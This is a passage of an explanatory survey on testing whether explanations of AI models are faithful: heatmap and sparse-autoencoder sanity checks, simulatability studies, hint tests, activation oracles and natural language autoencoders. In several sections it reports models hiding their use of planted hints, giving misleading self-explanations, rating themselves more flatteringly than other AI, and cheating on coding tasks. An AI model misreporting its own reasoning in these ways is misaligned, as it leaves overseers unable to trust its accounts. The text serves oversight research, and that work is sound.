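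Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD, fills the gaps with slightly noisy blends of the surrounding pixels, so that a network can't easily detect them. Eval-X instead trains a single substitute model on images with a random half of their pixels hidden. The substitute learns to handle gaps, and because the gaps are placed at random during training, their positions reveal nothing about the label. Eval-X also takes less computation than the method of Hooker and colleagues, who had to create 540 altered image collections and train five networks on each. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) questions whether retraining is always necessary, given how much computation it takes.

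Even with these repairs, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking explanation methods by ROAR results alone, because a change in accuracy may partly reflect the geometry of the removed area. ROAR also measures the new networks' accuracy against human-supplied labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg would keep out of a test of faithfulness.

Much of this trouble comes from trying to remove information. A tester can instead replace the postcode on a loan form with another real one, which gives an application the bank might well receive. But giving a part-time student a surgeon's income creates an applicant unlike any in the model's training data, and the model's output may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants. Each swap also compares only two values. If the model is just as likely to refuse applicants from the new postcode, the refusal will stand and the postcode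 will look irrelevant.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also test an explanation method by keeping the input the same and changing the model. They apply the method to a network whose internal values are random, so it has learned nothing. If the method still produces a convincing explanation of how this network recognises birds, an equally convincing explanation of a trained network is poor evidence that the trained network works that way.

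Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this control on heatmap methods for images. They randomised a trained network one layer at a time, from output to input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images, because the labels were unrelated to the pictures. If a heatmap for a medical scan looked the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

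Heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially, as they should, when the researchers randomised parts of the network. Those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed however much of the network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the researchers took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation between the original and new heatmaps fell to about zero almost at once. Yet the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies its result by the pixel values. Someone checking by eye could easily have mistaken a heatmap of a largely random network for a real explanation.

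A method can fail this test even when its explanations depend on the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one obvious object, the heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another the shape. Guided BackProp passed the test on these pictures. It highlighted the object that determined the answer, and its heatmaps differed from those for a random network.

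Passing the control also proves little. A method that turned a network's internal values into a meaningless pattern would pass easily, because the pattern would change whenever those values changed. The control can expose a method that is insensitive to the model, but a method that passes may still describe the model wrongly.

### Sparse autoencoders

The same problem reappeared with explanations of activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components from a very long list:

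activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, and each z is how strongly that component is active. At any one time, z is zero for most components. Researchers hope that each component corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as legal terminology. To label a component, they have a language model read passages in which it is active and write a description. They then show a language model passages with certain words marked, and ask it to use the description to judge which markings are correct. A description scores well if the model gets most of these right.

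Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to trained language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion internal values, and to versions with random values. The description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones. As a control, they also gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. Scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the scoring can detect when there is nothing to describe.

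The descriptions of the random models may still have been correct. A random network receives a consistent code for each word and passes some of that information on, so it too will have a component that is active on the word "court", and "active on the word court" describes that component correctly. But a high score isn't evidence that the model learned a concept in training. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each component. In the trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The average description score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models.

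Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the components stayed fixed at random values, and training could affect only which inputs activated each one. The table compares these partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones. Reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

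| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single components and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precision when editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |

These results are striking, but in one version the "random" components were partly trained. Each could move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. At that limit, 64% of the component's squared length still comes from the random start, and training can determine the other 36%, which leaves plenty of room to learn.

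Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known components, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true components, mainly the most frequent ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well from mostly wrong components.

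### Dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the fish's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions shown. The scanner measured so many points that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI models has a similar problem. The paper collects cases in which heatmaps, sparse autoencoders and even experiments on a network's internal parts gave plausible explanations of random networks. It also reports its own experiment on a random version of the language model BERT. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The network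 had learned nothing about sentiment or anything else, but its activations still depended on the words in the review.

The proposed remedy is a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to many random ones, and choose some measure of success, such as the probe's accuracy. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks).

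A small p means a random network would rarely do as well as the trained one. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 random networks, p can fall to about 0.01. The test is practical for a method that works on a finished model, because the random networks don't need to be trained.

The paper tried the test on three kinds of information that a probe might find, using 100 random networks each time:

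- **Sentiment:** probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but on no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech:** only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Locations of places:** here the language model was Pythia, and the random versions kept its learned codes for words. Those codes alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers improved on it slightly, and the final layers were far above the random ones.

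So the test doesn't reject everything. It separates what the trained layers added from what was already available in the words. Its result also depends on what the researchers randomise. If they had randomised the word codes in the third experiment too, the comparison would have included geographical knowledge stored in those codes, and the trained model would probably have looked better. The paper recommends that researchers report which kind of random network they used and why.

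It is less clear how to apply this control to self-explanations. A language model with random internal values writes gibberish, so nearly any trained model would do better, and the comparison would not show whether the trained model's stated reasons were the real ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the random-network test "a low bar". A probe can show that an activation contains information without showing that the model uses it. A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. Its example is a very small network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The network still gives the right output when B is switched off, which fits the explanation that A produces the output. But it also gives the right output when only A is switched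 off, so the explanation that B produces it fits just as well. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

A different experiment can decide between these explanations. If we set the input to 0 but force A to be 1, the output becomes 1, whereas it would be 0 if only B mattered. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, leaving the one that includes both. The case of the applicant with the bad postcode and large debts needs a similar test. Fixing either problem alone doesn't reverse the refusal, but adding either one to an otherwise good application produces a refusal.

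It is obvious which parts to force in a network this small, but in a large one, two routes to the same answer may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish them. The paper recommends that researchers then report every explanation that fits the evidence, instead of just the one their method found.

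## Does the explanation help predict what the model will do?

A faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do when the input changes. If a loan officer reads that the model refused an applicant because of his postcode, she should be able to predict what it will do with the same application from another district. Without the explanation, she would learn that the postcode matters only if she thought to change it and run the model again.

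Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. The observer can be a person, like the volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers, but most recent tests use language models, which can make hundreds of thousands of predictions cheaply.

### Subtracting what the observer already knew

An observer who predicts 79% of a lending model's answers correctly with an explanation might have predicted 70% without it, just by knowing how lenders usually behave. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the observer predict the model's answer to a changed input twice. The first time, she sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the changed input. The second time, she also sees the explanation.

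Testing the observer on a changed input also matters, because an explanation can reveal the model's answer to the original one. From "The income is too low to approve this loan," the observer can tell that the model refused the loan, even if the stated reason is false. Sun avoids this problem by testing only explanations that select parts of the input, since these add no new text.

Mayne and colleagues turn the two accuracies into one score:

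Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation produced 30% of the possible improvement. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same score. A score of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative score means she did better without it. The score is unstable when the observer is already very accurate without the explanation. If she starts at 98%, one more correct prediction in a hundred raises the score by 0.5.

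### Planted hints

In most earlier tests of self-explanations, researchers planted a reason for the model's answer. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answered B with the hint and something else without it, the hint had affected the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. This was valuable evidence because the researchers knew a real reason for the answer, which they usually don't.

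The test gives no information about a model's explanations if the model ignores the hint. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem, and quote Anthropic as saying of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. The model rarely gave a consistently wrong answer to their exam questions, and when it did, the answer key often seemed to be wrong. They therefore had to use hints that pointed to random options, including correct ones.

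Hint tests are also narrow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

Models are becoming less susceptible to planted hints, but they may still have many reasons that they don't state. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 judged loan applications differently depending on a sentence about religion, which nobody had planted as a hint. A test built on ordinary inputs can keep working as models improve, because a model's answers should always depend on something in the input.

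### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues built such a test from seven public datasets, taking 1,000 pairs of inputs from each. In six of them, a model read a short profile and answered a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one group or another. For the profiles, the second input in each pair was another entry from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Using existing entries avoided the strange inputs that artificial edits can produce.

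They tested 18 models from five families. Five language models served as observers, and four of these were also among the 18. Self-explanations significantly improved prediction for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (normalized gains of 11% to 37%).

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest gain) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
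| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest gain) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

A small model had the highest gain. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models explained themselves better, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users helped observers more than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

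The average gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In a smaller trial on questions about social stereotypes, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B scored 9.4% and 2.9%, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets. Self-explanations may be least informative on the subjects where people most want to check a model's motives, though the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

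Explanations fall short of perfect prediction partly because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no explanation of a single answer could fix. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach a gain of 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only about a third of the shortfall.

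### Would anyone's explanation do?

Any sensible explanation might have helped the observers, even one from a writer who knew nothing about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference (points) |
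| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every model family. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the short time in the job, while Claude emphasised low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the employee had more education and had been in the job longer, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly when they had read its own explanation, and incorrectly when they had read the other model's.

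Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks. The differences are statistically solid, but other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the improvement in observers' predictions. Most of the improvement therefore came from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer.

The observers may be part of the reason. When a model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as explanations correcting the observers' mistakes. But an explanation could also make observers less inclined to expect a different answer just by making the original one sound firm. A control explanation that expressed confidence without giving reasons would help distinguish these two effects.

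### Highly misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers wrongly predict what the model will do after reading it. The share of explanations that were highly misleading ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and hit the men. Its stated principle predicts that it would continue straight both times, but its choices fit a preference for saving women. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

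The label "highly misleading" is a little too strong for the whole 5–15%, because the definition doesn't require that observers would have predicted correctly without the explanation. Some of these cases may be answers that nobody could have foreseen. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly struggle to put into words how they use the features most relevant to a task. When models estimated people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation had changed, but not if race, sex or age had. For breast cancer, misleading explanations were 83% more common if radiation therapy had changed. The failures therefore don't look like a general attempt to hide prejudice.

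### Explaining odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

Yes/no questions about short profiles are a small part of what language models do. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a test based on behaviour that arises in ordinary use, so they built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. The system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
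2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigator model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge model reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation.

One investigation concerned an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first input, then adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

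The error was just as common when the function appeared without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error occurred about 57% of the time. Names that suggest the limits of a range evidently mislead the model, even though it traces the arithmetic correctly along the way.

Karvonen and colleagues base their answer key only on measured results, because the investigator's written explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits the investigator thought worth trying.

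### Three tools that didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether tools that read a model's activations would help an observer judge these claims. They tested three:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the labelled components that are active.

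The observer saw the conversation and the claim, and could use a tool up to five times before estimating the probability that the claim was true. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

The scores below are AUROC, the chance that an observer gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

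| What the observer had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the three observers predict better than they did from the conversation alone, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second studied model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers varied how much of the tools' output the observer could see.

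The tools' output did influence the observers. In one case, when asked for a good small model to build a chatbot, Gemma recommended one that can't generate text. The observer had to judge the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the observer correctly doubted that the reminder would help. In another case, Gemma filled in a Twitch channel name, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned, copying it from a default value in an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

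Such successes and failures roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions made the observer more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This lowered the observer's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the descriptions. These usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a causal link were common, but they mostly repeated what the observer could already see in the conversation. Adding these hints to the observer's predictions improved the score by 0.001.

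The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a secret and asked an investigator to find it. A secret tends to show up in the activations as a concept that is absent from the conversation. In the function example, the observer can already see the names "max" and "min" but lacks the link between them and the error. A description can be correct about what an activation represents without explaining what the model did with it, so the null result doesn't show that the descriptions are false.

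Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their descriptions mainly as a source of hypotheses for researchers to check. Karvonen and colleagues question this use too, at least for explaining a specific behaviour. They took four published cases in which the descriptions had suggested a cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But guessing the cause of a known behaviour is easier than noticing the behaviour, and descriptions may still help researchers search large numbers of conversations for something strange.

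### Why the two studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that models' self-explanations helped predict what the models would do. In their main experiment, Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from tools that read activations didn't help. The results differ partly because the studies tested different kinds of explanation, but that can't be the whole reason, because Karvonen and colleagues also showed observers the models' own explanations and again found no improvement.

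The behaviour also differed. A yes/no decision about a patient depends on a short list of features, and the changed input alters one or two of them, so an explanation that names the most important features is almost enough to predict the next answer. CHIVE selects behaviour because it is unexpected, and the cause may be a single phrase in a long prompt. Many of the cases are also mistakes, and a model that could report that the names "max" and "min" had misled it would probably not have made the error.

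How much an explanation helps may also depend on the observer's strength. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's score from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%. Observers as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 may work out more for themselves and so learn less from an explanation.

A bank that uses a language model to judge application forms is closer to the first setting, so the model's self-explanations probably help somewhat in predicting its decisions. There is much less reason to rely on them when the same model behaves oddly in a long conversation.

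### Training models to predict themselves

Training might improve models that explain their odd behaviour badly. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, was trained on about 37,000 claims. Both improved substantially on new claims, including claims from a different source of conversations, and did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8. The training also helped with planted hints, which it had not included. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not.

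Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers, but they misled strong ones because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

The models also did not seem to be introspecting, since another model could learn as much about them from the same data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as that model predicted its own.

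*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reached a similar conclusion without training. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the estimates with measured rates across nine evaluations. The table gives the average correlation with the model's real behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
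| --- | --- |
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's statements about itself were no more informative than its statements about AI in general, and they were more flattering. Where a high rate would be harmful, models gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. These findings concern general tendencies, not the reasons for a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation of one response may not represent a tendency across many situations, so the model would have no information about it to draw on.

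They also found that training a model on its own record changes the behaviour it is learning to predict, so the trained model partly describes how it behaved before training. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions did not improve.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries a different arrangement. It adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, which answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. The observer shares the assistant's weights (the internal values set by training), but its training rewards only accuracy about the assistant. The training data include questions about edited prompts, produced with CHIVE. On five kinds of misbehaviour that the training did not target, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, the average AUROC scores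 were:

| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Trained observer role | 0.907 |
| The same training given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A different, more capable model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper takes as evidence of privileged access. But those two models did worse than the outside model that simply read the conversation, so something other than a lack of access may have held them back. The paper also studied only one assistant, and the cheating test had only 40 items. Still, the score of 0.907 doesn't depend on why the observer does well, so a developer could use such an observer without knowing whether it has privileged access.

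*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples to copy, helps self-prediction generalise across kinds of task. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence on whether models have any privileged access as mixed, and the results here are consistent with that.

### Good predictions from false explanations

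*Position* (2026) separates a model's descriptions of its own behaviour, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one", from descriptions of internal mechanisms. Prediction tests check only the descriptions of behaviour.

Claude says that it carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59, but it actually uses two parallel computations. An observer who believes Claude's explanation will correctly predict that it answers 96 to 37 + 59. She could have predicted this without an explanation, so neither the false explanation nor a true one would improve her prediction. The test could distinguish the two only on sums that Claude gets wrong. In general, the more predictable a model's behaviour is, the less a prediction test can reveal about its explanations.

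*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking directly whether a model's decision and its report about that decision rely on shared computation. Researchers can examine this without interpreting the report. Finding shared computation would show that the two are connected, but the report could still be wrong.

The score also depends on which changed inputs the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as the changed input became less like the original. If the two inputs differ too much, the observer needs information that isn't in the explanation. Mayne's team cites an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. This explanation doesn't help an observer predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as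 a dollar bill, because the observer doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, base each test on the explanation being tested. A language model reads the explanation and works out what it implies for five edited situations, and the researchers then run the studied model on each one. This checks what the explanation claims, but it can favor cautious explanations, because one that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test than one that tries to describe the model's whole strategy.

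Kim and colleagues also show how much a machine observer's general knowledge can contribute to its score. In one test on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a language model that wrote explanations without examining the classifier scored 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. It could presumably guess that more prior crimes would raise the predicted risk. When Kim and colleagues removed the number of prior crimes from the data and retrained the classifier, the score fell to 0.54. Retraining may have changed the classifier in other ways, but the drop suggests that the high score depended little on knowledge of that particular classifier. Comparing predictions made with and without the explanation removes much of this effect, so there is good reason to distrust simulatability scores that lack such a baseline.

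Kim and colleagues also use prediction to improve explanations. Their system drafts an explanation, splits it into claims, and tests the doubtful ones by editing the input and running the model again. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. On a computer game where the studied models pursued unusual goals, this raised the score from 0.17 to 0.46. When the system reflected on its draft without running tests, the score was only 0.18, although the text was almost equally fluent in every version. The method and the score both rely on editing the game and watching what the model does, so some improvement was to be expected. Even after checking, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

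### When one model's reasoning persuades another

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) ran a similar-sounding test in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* They took one model's chain of thought, removed any explicit statement of the answer, gave it to other models in place of their own reasoning, and measured how often the models agreed. On a set of medical calculations, agreement rose from 25% to 66%.

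The models often agreed on wrong answers. Accuracy rose much less than agreement. It averaged 29% without any reasoning and ranged from 23% to 39% with another model's reasoning, depending on which model wrote it. After one small model had further training, agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

In this experiment, the readers answer the question themselves, whereas in a prediction test they say what the original model would do with a different question. If several models read that an applicant's income is too low to repay the loan, they may all refuse him, even if the first model refused because of his postcode. Their agreement would show that the reasoning leads readers to that conclusion, but not how the first model reached it. Pal and colleagues therefore present such agreement as a different property from faithfulness.

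Agreement among models may be closer to a measure of plausibility. In a small study, 15 researchers in computer science and healthcare gave higher ratings to the kinds of reasoning that produced more agreement among models. This pattern is tentative because the study compared only four ways of producing the reasoning. If it holds, replacing human judges with a panel of language models would bring back the problem with agreement scores, because an explanation could produce agreement across the whole panel without being true of the model that wrote it.

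## How can a machine check an explanation by decoding it?

A second model can check a description of an activation by trying to rebuild the activation from it, without judging whether the description is convincing. Suppose a bank's language model has read a loan application, and someone describes its activation at that point, which is a list of numbers. The second model receives only the description, without the application or the decision, and produces its own list of numbers. If the original activation reflected the postcode and the description mentions only income, the rebuilt list should differ from the original. A computer measures the difference, so a loan officer's beliefs about lending don't affect the score.

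### Neuron labels and activation oracles

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied a simpler version of this idea to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. A neuron is a small unit that produces one number for each word or word fragment the model reads. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, GPT-4 looked at passages alongside a neuron's numbers and wrote a label for the neuron. It then used the label to guess the numbers, and the label's score depended on how well the guesses matched the real numbers. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 reached 0.8 out of a possible 1.

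Even the high scores were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and the labels covered only half of the phrases that activated their neurons. The original score used just ten passages, five of them chosen because they activated the neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Ten passages would probably not include "2001", so the wrong label could still get a perfect score. The paper also found little or no evidence that the labelled neurons affected the model's behaviour as their labels implied.

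Activation oracles answer questions about whole activations instead of labelling single neurons. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as which words came just before an activation. They then tested the oracles on 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. It also often guessed wrong, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

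An oracle may also recover the nearby text from the activation and answer from that text alone. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested this with 54 phrases that a model had written both when solving a complete problem and when solving one with information missing. Because the wording was identical, the oracle could only distinguish the two problems by using other information in the activations. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes remedies, including better training conversations and activations from several layers.

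All of these oracles are trained partly on questions with known answers, but researchers don't have such answers for the internal states they most want to understand. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can do most of its training without them, because its output can be compared with the original activation.

### From activation to text and back

The NLA of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consists of two language models, both adapted from the model they wanted to study. The verbalizer writes the description and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it:

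1. The researchers run the studied model on a text and record its activation, h, at one layer. For their main tests, they chose a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description. At one position in the prompt, h replaces the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbalizer never sees the text that produced h, and it writes four or five short snippets.
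3. The reconstructor reads only the description. It contains the studied model's layers up to the one that produced h, plus a final calculation that converts its own activation into a guess, ĥ.
4. A computer compares ĥ with h.

Unmodified copies of the model can't do this. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never encountered an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both halves on examples, which is called a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts that broke off at random points and summarised what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. The summaries were educated guesses, since Claude wrote them without seeing any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge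 that this introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, the two halves train together to reduce the reconstruction loss:

Loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The expression ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. If h were (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ were (0.8, 0.6), the result would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The calculation is the same for real activations, which contain thousands of numbers.

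The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), in which the average activation is h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

If the loss were 0.08 and guessing the average gave an error of 0.32, FVE would be 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.32 = 0.75. For the three Claude models in the study, FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Each doubling of training steps adds roughly the same amount to FVE, so progress slows as training continues.

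Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to move ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer affects the loss only through the words it produces, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training scores each one by the reconstructor's error and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

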